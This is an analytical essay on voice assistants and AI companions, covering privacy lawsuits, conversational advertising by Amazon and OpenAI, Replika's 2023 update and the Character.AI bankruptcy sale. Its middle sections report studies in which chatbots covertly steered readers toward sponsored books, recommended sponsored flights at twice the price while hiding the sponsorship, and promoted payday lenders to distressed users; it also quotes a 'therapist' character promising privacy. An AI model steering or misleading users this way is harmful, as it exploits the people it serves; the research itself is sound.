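Illinois has a stricter rule, requiring companies to get informed consent to collect biometric data such as the voiceprints used by Alexa's voice ID. Amazon argued that it had obtained proper consent when customers set up the feature, but the judge called it a "close call" and let the case continue, according to Taft's *Amazon Alexa Users' BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss*.

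The judge later certified a class of Illinois residents whose voiceprints Amazon had created since June 2014. An update to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) noted that the parties hadn't settled as of early October 2026 and were due to begin mediation on 29 October. Even here, the dispute is about whether people properly agreed, not whether voice ID is good for them.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

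Apple and Google denied wrongdoing but agreed to settle similar cases. At the end of 2024 Apple agreed to pay $95 million, up to $20 per device, over claims that Siri had activated by mistake and recorded private conversations. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million over mistaken recordings by Google Assistant.

Some of the Siri plaintiffs believed that their private conversations had led to advertisements, such as ones for Air Jordan trainers they had talked about. Apple replied that it had never sold Siri data or used it to build marketing profiles. The settlement doesn't show which side was right, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The 2024 audit of voice assistants found no advertising labels that came from Siri.

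The amounts also don't reliably show which business model is riskier for users. Apple, which earns most of its money from hardware, paid more than Google, an advertising company. Either company's devices could have recorded a conversation by mistake.

### Disclosure and the user's interests

Judges have mostly considered whether a company disclosed a practice, and seldom whether the practice served the user. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Data Privacy Claims* (2024) describes disclosure in the privacy policy as "almost always a key question" when companies try to get such class actions dismissed. The article covers a case in which Google relied on such disclosure to defeat claims about data from other companies' Android apps.

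The Justice Department argued that Amazon violated COPPA by keeping children's recordings forever when it didn't need them for that long. Disclosing the practice would not have been a defence to that claim. Lasnik, by contrast, found nothing deceptive about keeping adults' recordings indefinitely, because Amazon had disclosed it. The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This is closer to a test of whether a practice is good for users. The government included an unfairness claim in the 2023 case, but Amazon settled before a judge could weigh the harm against the benefits.

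Judges have good reasons to concentrate on disclosure. Customers disagree about whether it is delightful or creepy when Alexa remembers a nephew's birthday, and judges have no special skill in deciding which customers Amazon should design for. Companies also need to know in advance what they may do. Written promises give regulators something to enforce, since the FTC could accuse Amazon of deception over deletion only because Amazon had promised it. Not every customer has to read the policies, as long as researchers and journalists read them and object publicly. If legislators want makers to put users' interests first, they can legislate a duty of loyalty instead of leaving judges to invent one.

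I find this defence persuasive when a speaker is used as a kitchen timer, but less so when it is a companion. People accept the terms when they set up a speaker, before they can know what they will be telling it three years later. Amazon can change the terms in the meantime, and Rothstein noted in *Gray* that anyone who keeps using Alexa after a change accepts it. Lasnik similarly found that Tesoriero had consented to any later false wakes because she went on living with the device after she sued.

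Continued use is fair evidence of consent when stopping is easy, but much weaker evidence when the user would miss the assistant or when someone else in the home bought the speaker, as Tesoriero's husband did.

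## Selling through conversation

The lawsuits over Alexa concerned what Amazon does with recordings after a conversation has ended. Amazon now also sells advertising within the conversation, so an assistant that consoles a user over a lost match can also offer a pizza and take the order. There is good evidence that chatbots can steer shoppers, but it is much less certain that they do so more effectively once people have grown fond of them.

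### Amazon's conversational advertisements

Alexa for Shopping, which replaced Rufus in May 2026, works in Amazon's app, on its website and on Echo devices. Customers need neither Prime nor an Echo to use it. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* describes how conversations carry over between devices. A parent can plan a child's science project aloud with an Echo, then open the app and ask for the supplies without explaining the project again. Customers can also tell the assistant to buy something automatically when its price falls to a chosen level. Axios notes that these features rely heavily on Amazon keeping a history of what people buy and say.

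Customers' interactions with the assistant grew 570% in a year, according to Constantin. In November, Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, reported that invited American customers could also order by texting a phone contact named Alexa Shopping, which appears in the same contact list as their friends and family. Amazon didn't say whether the assistant's texts would carry advertisements.

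Amazon already sells advertising through its assistants, and Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes several formats. In Alexa for Shopping, sponsored products appear among the assistant's suggestions, and clickable prompts on product pages open a conversation about a brand. Amazon says nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt continue the conversation about the brand. On Alexa+, someone who says "show me mirrorless cameras" sees a sponsored camera in the results and can ask about it or tell Alexa to add it to the cart. Amazon automatically enrols companies that already buy sponsored advertisements, so some may be advertising through Alexa without having specifically chosen to.

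Amazon tells advertisers that a parent who asks Alexa for the best lamp for a child's room has expressed "intent, context, and preference in natural language". This pitch doesn't rely on the parent's affection for Alexa. The parent wants to see lamps, so an advertisement for one is hardly an intrusion, but the advertiser's payment affects which lamp the parent sees.

On 23 June Amazon went further with Alexa+ Agentic Ads, which let a user see an advertisement, ask questions and buy without leaving the conversation. The ads began on Echo Show devices, selling Papa Johns pizza and concert tickets for three musicians. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes a user who asks Alexa for dinner ideas on a Friday night, sees an advertisement for Papa Johns and starts an order. In this example, Alexa remembers the user's favourite toppings from past conversations and suggests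 a large pepperoni for "a relaxing night in".

The user asked for dinner ideas, and a company paid to be one of them. The assistant that was helping with dinner then starts selling, using the toppings the user mentioned on another occasion. Remembering them is useful to the user, but here it also serves the sale. The remark about a relaxing night in adds an appeal to mood, which one would expect from a salesperson but perhaps not from an assistant helping with recipes.

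### How ChatGPT's advertisements differ

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Amazon still earns nearly eighty times as much from advertising.

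ChatGPT shows advertisements only on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that they appear below the answer with a label, and that a separate system chooses them. By default the chat model has no access to them. OpenAI says advertisers can't change ChatGPT's answers, though outsiders have no easy way to check. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes an ad format, introduced in October, that shows several pictures while ChatGPT is generating an image.

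According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, the system that picks the advertisements uses a language model to work out what the user wants from several turns of conversation, then runs an auction among advertisers. If users leave personalisation on, their past chats and ChatGPT's memories can also affect which advertisements they see. Free users can turn off the advertisements by accepting fewer messages a day.

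OpenAI's launch example, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, also involves dinner. Someone asks for help planning a potluck, and a labelled card for an enchilada kit appears under the advice. A user can easily ignore the card, and OpenAI forbids advertisers to imitate ChatGPT's voice. In Amazon's example, by contrast, Alexa itself makes the offer, and conversation with Alexa is the format's main attraction.

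In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) compared six AI services in May and found that the main advertising systems kept a visible boundary between advertisements and answers. Microsoft's Copilot puts advertisements below the answer, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertisements. The comparison doesn't cover Alexa+, whose agentic format appeared in June.

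Companies keep this boundary by choice. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of advertisements woven into chatbots' answers, found that telling a model to advertise lowered its performance on some benchmarks by only about 2%. Amazon is willing to work on both sides of the boundary. In September it began a pilot that sells ad space in ChatGPT through its own advertising platform (Adams, 2026, *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT*).

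### A chatbot told to sell books

A chatbot that argues for a product can sell far more of it than one that only displays it. The best evidence comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study in which 2,012 American eBook readers each chose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

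Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one group, the chatbot listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For another, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. A third group got the same persuasion along with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. For the last group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

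| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chat, sponsored book listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
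| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chat window made no clear difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade added 34 points, and it did so with all five models. So the main danger is in the instructions the maker gives the chatbot. A sponsored camera in a row of results on an Echo Show resembles the neutral list. A pizza that Alexa recommends in its own words is closer to persuasion, although there is no evidence that Amazon tells Alexa+ to disparage other pizzas.

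Talking down the alternatives seems to have worked best on the readers. The chatbots almost always praised sponsored books lavishly, but readers were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot also added caveats about the others or described them flatly. They also chose it more often when the chatbot tailored its pitch to them. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. The chatbots rarely made things up. This makes the steering hard to catch, since a lukewarm description of a good novel needn't contain any false statements.

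The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be chance. By a rough calculation, the data fit anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points, so they don't show that labels are useless. The researchers also ran the labelled condition a couple of weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people.

### What participants thought of their choices

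After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those who had been persuaded to choose a book valued it as much as those who had found their own.

I read the result less dramatically. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to their book. Most of them evidently didn't care much which book they got, and people who don't care are easy to steer. They might be harder to persuade when buying a mattress. Persuasion changed which book people picked, but it didn't increase the share who wanted their book enough to turn down the money. That effect is worth a lot to a sponsor but less to a shop that sells all the books.

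The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let people decide again. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only about a third had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels all along, so they had probably read the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

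In the group that faced unlabelled, unconcealed persuasion, 22.3% of people said they had noticed some bias. The 17.9% in the table is instead the group's average score for accuracy. The researchers asked those who had noticed bias which books the chatbot had favoured, scored them by the share of their answers that were right, and gave everyone else zero. People who noticed bias were right about 80% of the time, so the low average mostly reflects how many noticed nothing.

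When the chatbot was instructed to hide its persuasion, only 14.6% of readers noticed any bias, but it sold fewer sponsored books, so a maker has to give up some sales to hide the steering better. Steering can still be profitable when few users notice it and even fewer leave, and more than three-quarters of these readers missed the persuasion when the chatbot had no instructions to hide it.

### The flight at twice the price

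Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to sell, whereas Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when a company only states a preference. Each of 23 models played the assistant on a flight-booking site. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see, included a request, but not a requirement, to favour certain airlines. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

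Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The models had the same kind of instruction, so how a company trains its model can evidently protect users to some extent. In a further test, many models didn't disclose that a recommendation was sponsored. GPT-5.1 left this out 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus, which had recommended the flight least often of these four, left it out 98% of the time.

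Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose requests suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) later examined the effect of wealth with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 made the sponsored recommendation nearly 80 percentage points more likely, while raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the likelihood by at most 7 points. The recommendation seems to have depended mainly on whether the user could afford the flight, and hardly at all on what the site would earn. A companion that remembers someone's job, house and holidays would have plenty of evidence of what they can afford.

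No people took part in these tests, so they show what models will recommend, not what anyone would buy. Most of the models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones can also be misled by a shop when they buy things for a user. In *CAVEAT* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, bought the best product every time in a simulated shop. When the researchers added sponsored placement, this fell to 63.3%. In a related test, moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised purchases of it from none in 60 attempts to 48. People who let an assistant buy things automatically may not find out, because they never see what else was on the page.

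### Asking for a comparison

Users can defend themselves well against a model mildly biased toward sponsors. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with ten freely downloadable models and two from OpenAI. They added a short request to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the downloadable models and from 53.0% to zero on OpenAI's.

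The paper's title credits the table, but the request also told the model to choose the cheapest flight. Another version, without the table, told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and asked it not to discuss sponsorship. That cut the rate to 2.4% on the downloadable models and 6.5% on OpenAI's, so much of the benefit probably comes from stating clearly what you want. That is harder to do when you want a present for your mother than when you want the cheapest flight.

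The exact starting rates are somewhat uncertain because the researchers used other models to classify the replies. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations in the same replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the classifying model. The benefit of asking for a comparison was nearly the same with each model.

The study also tested a user in financial distress, with payday lenders as the sponsors. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 100 of their trials, and the downloadable models did so in 96% of theirs. The researchers counted any mention of a lender as promotion, even a warning, but a manual check suggested warnings were rare. They didn't try the comparison request here. They argue that someone who urgently needs money is in no position to shop around, and that only better safety training for the models would help.

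Asking for a neutral comparison is also a poor defence with a companion product. A speaker without a screen can't show a table, and few people would listen to nine flights read aloud. More importantly, people have to be a little suspicious to ask for a neutral comparison, and they are seldom suspicious of something they confide in.

### Does attachment make steering easier?

The people who chose books had used their chatbot for only a few minutes. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could make persuasion stronger, as trust builds, or weaker, as people grow sceptical. To find out which, researchers would have to vary both how attached people are to a chatbot and whether it promotes sponsored products. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

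The number it would need to measure is

**I = (Aₛ − A₀) − (Nₛ − N₀)**

Here Aₛ is the share of attached users who choose a given product when the chatbot promotes it, and A₀ is the share who choose it otherwise. Nₛ and N₀ are the same shares for users who aren't attached. In an invented example, promotion raises the product's share from 20% to 70% among attached users and from 20% to 60% among the others. Then I is 10 points, which means attachment has made steering more effective.

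Subtracting A₀ and N₀ is essential because attached users may buy more, or like different things, without being any easier to steer. For the same reason, Amazon's figures on how much Alexa users spend can't show whether attachment makes users easier to steer.

The experiment would be large but feasible. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people per condition to detect a difference of 10 points. Detecting an interaction (I) of 10 points would take about 800 people in each of four groups, or 3,200 in total. Researchers could vary the chatbot's warmth for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did, and then have everyone shop, preferably with their own money.

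For now the evidence is indirect. In the jelly bean experiment, the closest one on robots, an appeal to the robot's happiness worked better than an appeal to its competence. But the participants had only just met the robot, so the appeal worked without attachment, and a wrong guess mattered much less to them than a bad purchase would.

Research on humanlike design supports the same conclusion only indirectly, because the studies of trust and closeness described earlier didn't measure whether people then bought what the machine recommended.

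In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that people trust chatbots for their fluency, responsiveness and apparent empathy, and that we should regard them as highly skilled salespeople instead of companions. They do not test this with an experiment. Their advice is sound for shoppers, but it treats the two roles as alternatives when a product like Alexa+ can fill both.

Influencers are perhaps the nearest commercial precedent. Followers can feel that they know an influencer who has never heard of them, and brands pay for that person's recommendations because they expect sales. But influencers also offer a large audience and a reputation for knowing about products such as make-up or running shoes. A fan who buys the shoes may be acting on affection, on respect for the influencer's judgement or on having heard of the shoes for the first time. A user's fondness for a companion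 doesn't give it expertise in running, though the user might not notice the difference between liking it and having reason to trust its advice.

Attachment may not add much to a chatbot's ability to sell. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI was as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. Chatbots evidently don't need a relationship to be persuasive. The fear-of-missing-out messages that delayed people's goodbyes worked as well after five minutes with the chatbot as after 15. If a chatbot can already get 61% of strangers to choose a sponsored book, attachment has less room to raise that figure.

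Rijo (2026) reports that Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+. Company data can't settle whether this is because people trust the assistant more or because Alexa+ is simply better at finding the film they want.

I suspect attachment matters mainly because it gives a companion more chances to pitch products and more information about the user to put in each pitch, and less because it makes each pitch more convincing. In the book experiment, people chose sponsored books more often when the pitches were tailored to them. Those chatbots had only a few minutes of conversation to draw on, while Amazon's assistant can draw on years of it.

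### Eight weeks of passing remarks

Political persuasion is a test of whether chances to persuade matter so much. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general assistant resembling ChatGPT and gave registered voters four weeks to get used to it. Over that time, average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

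They then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end each person in one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

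The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a hypothetical vote, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Much of the difference came from a lack of opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, but basic income still never came up for 40% of the group.

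This can't be the whole explanation. Even if all of the effect came from the 60% who encountered the covert remarks, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The remarks were also weak. The assistant could mention basic income at most once in a relevant conversation, in passing, and software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

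The study suggests that three months of regular use doesn't make people easy to influence with hints. It is weaker evidence about attachment. Everyone had the same four weeks to get to know the assistant, so there was no comparison group of people new to it, and a small rise in trust is much less than fondness. Participants were also paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, many of which may have felt like chores.

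The 1 point also shouldn't reassure anyone much about shopping. Few people bring up basic income, but everyone has to eat, and a user who asks for dinner ideas gives the assistant an opening to recommend products. Swaying someone's choice between two similar pans also takes less persuasion than changing their mind about welfare policy. And a shopping assistant can recommend a product openly, the method that worked in both experiments.

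The result is more reassuring about slower influence. Qiu and Mei worry that assistants could gradually change what people want, for instance by making an expensive kitchen seem normal, and they note that this process is still poorly understood. Eight weeks of remarks about basic income resemble that process fairly well, and Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week. Years of remarks from a companion someone loves could still have a different effect.

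### Advertisements and lonely users

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bar advertisements from conversations that reveal "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT", which includes exclusive attachment and using it in place of human support. The rule also covers grief, loneliness, relationship distress and serious financial hardship. OpenAI also currently bans advertisements for dating apps and gambling, but it lets approved lenders advertise personal loans in the United States.

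A company trying to profit from its most attached users would be unlikely to write such a rule. But the rule doesn't show that OpenAI thinks attached users are easier to sell to. OpenAI says it wants to protect users' trust and to spare advertisers unsuitable placements. A holiday company, for example, gains nothing from an ad beneath an account of a funeral.

The rule depends on software recognising dependence, and a passing reference to a difficult subject doesn't necessarily keep advertisements away. It also applies to individual conversations, so someone who tells ChatGPT at midnight that it is their only friend could see an advertisement the next morning when they ask how to cook lentils. Even very attached people spend much of their time on everyday questions like this, so the rule protects them at their worst moments but still allows advertisements in most of their conversations.

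Amazon's announcements of its Alexa+ formats mention no similar exclusion, although they are sales material and Amazon may have one. Such an exclusion would be hard to apply to the pizza example. Someone with friends on the way and someone who orders every Friday because they have only Alexa to talk to might ask for dinner ideas in the same words.

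## When the maker changes, sells or ends the product

A maker that can put a pizza advertisement into a conversation can also change the rest of it. Buying a cloud-based companion gives the owner very little say over such changes.

### What the buyer owns

Someone who buys a talking robot owns its plastic case, motors, microphones and speaker, but its replies, character and memories depend on the maker's servers. If the maker stops paying for those servers, the robot can no longer talk. The maker can also replace the language model with a cheaper one overnight, delete what the companion remembers, or make an affectionate companion businesslike by editing a few lines of the model's instructions. It can raise the monthly fee or rewrite the terms as well.

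Owners can't prevent such changes by leaving the robot alone, because the changes happen outside the robot. Some Echo owners experienced a mild form of this in 2025, when Amazon removed the setting that kept their voice recordings on the device. Paro, a robotic seal that works offline, will respond to stroking until its parts wear out, even if its maker closes.

Remote control also lets a maker fix a security hole or stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. An owner who could block every update would block these fixes too. The best-studied case of a companion changing overnight began when a regulator tried to protect children.

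### Replika's change of character

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere without warning them.

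*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes companions that had flirted back before the update and now replied "let's change the subject". About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, so many took this as a rejection. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let only people who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version. The paper describes this as "just a month later", but it was seven weeks.

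To measure the reaction, the researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software classified each post's tone and searched for phrases suggesting mental health problems, such as "I feel alone".

| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Negative posts as a share of all posts | About 25% | About 38% |
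| Posts with mental health phrases | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The number of negative posts rose sixfold, mostly because people were posting four times as much. Negative posts as a share of all posts rose much less. That share didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal almost certainly caused the change in mood.

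The evidence on mental health is thinner. It consists of 63 posts, and people who weren't bothered by the update had little reason to post. The researchers also read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression. In 34 of them, the writers explicitly described their own struggles, and 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. These posts show that the update badly hurt some people, but not how many. About five times as many posts mentioned a refund as mentioned mental health, so a good part of the reaction came from customers who had lost something they had paid for.

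The researchers also surveyed 120 Replika users about grief, asking them to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to mourn Replika more than their favourite voice assistant, too. But Replika's chief executive had helped recruit them through the company's forums, so the comparison doesn't show how a devoted Alexa user would feel.

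The paper's most striking claim is that users feel closer to Replika than to their best human friend. This comes from another survey of 101 people on Replika forums. The survey asked about "your close friend", not a best friend, and participants rated a close relative above both Replika and the friend.

Researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update, to test whether being able to return to the old version would reduce mourning. Without that option, mourning averaged 51 out of 100 when the companion turned cold and lost interest in deep conversations, and 8 when it stayed the same. The option lowered mourning over the cold companion to 39, but raised it from 8 to 16 among people whose companion hadn't changed, perhaps because it made them suspect that the companion had.

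Updates that improve a companion can also upset users. In a similar experiment with 302 users, mourning scores averaged 14 when the companion did not change and 21 when it became better at understanding language. The average reached 40 when new abilities let the companion talk to 8,000 other people and be in love with 600 of them, although participants agreed that this version was technically more capable. All these participants were imagining an update, and most of those in the first experiment had no paid subscription, so the scores are only a rough guide to what a long-standing user would feel.

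### When the servers go off

When a maker closes, users lose the whole companion. The table compares three products that stopped working or lost most of their functions when their makers abandoned them.

| Product | Price when new | What ended it | What owners lost | What the maker offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo, a tabletop robot | $899 | The company ran out of money, and in 2019 announced that the servers would close | Most of its conversation and online features | A farewell message and a dance, performed by the robot |
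| Moxie, a robot for children | $799 | Its maker, Embodied, lost expected funding in December 2024 | The conversations, which depended on the cloud | No general refund, a letter to help parents explain the loss, and later a way to run the robot from a home computer |
| Astro for Business, a security robot | About $2,350 | Amazon dropped it in July 2024 | All functions, from September 2024 | A full refund, a $300 credit and the return of unused subscription fees |

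Amazon could afford to refund the businesses that had bought Astro for Business, its robot security guard. The failed startup behind Moxie couldn't afford refunds, and it sent a letter to the children who thought of the robot as a friend. Buyers who worry about being abandoned therefore have some reason to prefer a large company, although Amazon's wealth didn't keep Astro for Business going. Amazon's refunds also had little emotional loss to make up for, because few people grow fond of a machine that patrols a stockroom at night.

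Jibo's farewell is harder to judge. The robot thanked its owners for having it around, and many found this moving. The message was kinder than an error message, but the company was also using the robot's charm to deliver bad news when it had nothing else to offer. At least the farewell wasn't designed to keep anyone from leaving, as the manipulative farewells of some companion apps are.

### Charging people to keep a companion

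A maker may also keep the servers on and charge more for them. Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher at MIT, makes this argument in her 2021 book *The New Breed*, in a passage published by Lit Hub. She imagines the company behind the AI in the film *Her* telling its lovesick user to buy a $20,000 upgrade or lose her. She also discusses Sony's Aibo, a real robot dog that then cost $2,899.99 and came with three years of compulsory cloud service. Sony hadn't yet announced what the service would cost after that, and Darling asks whether the price would reflect the cost of the servers or what a household would pay to keep its dog "alive".

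She accepts that a subscription can be a sensible way to spread server costs among the people who still use the robot. She also compares attached owners with pet owners, who spend billions on vets and whose dogs were once stolen for ransom. A maker that raises the price far above its costs is more like the thieves than the vets, because owners would be paying it not to switch the robot off, whereas a vet charges to treat an illness that the vet didn't cause.

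Suppose a robot costs $10 a month to run and its owner would pay $80 a month not to lose it. Any monthly fee between those amounts leaves both the owner and the maker better off than a shutdown would. The fee determines how they split the $70 difference, with the owner's share falling from $60 at a $20 fee to $5 at a $75 fee. With no competition, the maker can charge almost $80.

Competition helps less than it would with a fridge. Say the owner would pay $30 a month for any good robot and the other $50 is attachment to this one. A rival offers an equally good robot for $12. The highest fee the owner will accept before switching is

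**P = r + A(1 − s)**

Here r is the rival's fee, A is the monthly value of the attachment, and s is the share of it that would survive a move to the new robot. If none of it survives, P is $62, which is still six times the running cost. If the owner could transfer enough of the old robot's memories and personality to keep half the attachment, P would fall to $37. For an owner with no attachment, P is $12.

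Makers also compete before the sale. A maker that expects to earn $52 a month above its costs for three years, $1,872 in total, can afford to discount the robot steeply. The discount may return some of that money to buyers as a group. But people can't easily predict how attached they will become to a machine, and the buyers who become most attached will pay for everyone's discount.

A right to a refund gives the owner some bargaining power. If an owner who left got back $360 of the purchase price, worth $10 a month over three years, the highest monthly fee would drop from $62 to $52. The refund protects the owner's money better than the relationship, since claiming it still means giving up the robot.

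Reputation can matter more if the maker still hopes to sell many robots. With 1,000 attached owners, the $62 fee brings in $52,000 a month above running costs. If each new robot earns $400 in profit, the fee leaves the maker worse off once bad publicity reduces sales by more than 130 robots a month. A growing company should worry about that, but one that has stopped selling robots has no sales to lose, so reputation protects owners least when a product is near its end.

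Replika offers some evidence that a backlash can make a company back down. Luka, which gained most of its customers by word of mouth, partly reversed its decision about a feature after users demanded refunds. That dispute was not about price, though. No study appears to have shown a maker raising its fee because owners were attached, and Darling describes this as a danger, not as something Sony has done.

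### The sale of Character.AI

A companion product can also continue after its maker is gone if a new owner takes it over, along with everything users have told it. Character.AI is the largest test of this so far.

The company had already ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In 2026 it settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide.

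On 12 October 2026, the company behind Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that it would wind down the platform if no suitable buyer appeared, and that it would keep billing subscribers as usual in the meantime. It also reminded users that they could export their data or delete their accounts.

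The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million for the app, the brand, the AI models and users' chats. Rijo (2026) examines the contract of 16 November in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract required a court order allowing the chats to move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises about privacy and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that.

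On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Some users had discussed suicide or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and doctors. The proposed terms would allow the buyer to ignore deletion requests and resell the data, although Character.AI had said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

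Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a "therapist" character that told testers their words would stay "just between you and me". A language model produced that sentence because it fit the role, and it had no control over what the company did with the conversation. A user in distress could hardly be expected to recognize this.

The judge accepted the opening bid on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), citing a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, reported that the court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

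Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The winning bid works out to about $1.50 for each of the 21 million American accounts, and it also covers the brand, the apps and the models.

Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says user information is moving so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer.

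The court has not approved the sale. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) listed the sale hearing for 3 and 4 December, but the court moved it to 7 and 8 December. On 6 December, Faisal (2026) still described the hearing as upcoming in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. The company hopes to complete the sale around the end of December.

Character.AI's argument about continuity has merit, because someone who has talked to the same character for two years would lose it if the chats weren't transferred. But the transfer also gives the buyer access to what that person confided. The company's announcement contains no specific limits on how the buyer may use the chats, only a statement that the buyer is committed to "high safety and privacy standards". The final terms may be stricter than those of November, and the judge could add conditions.

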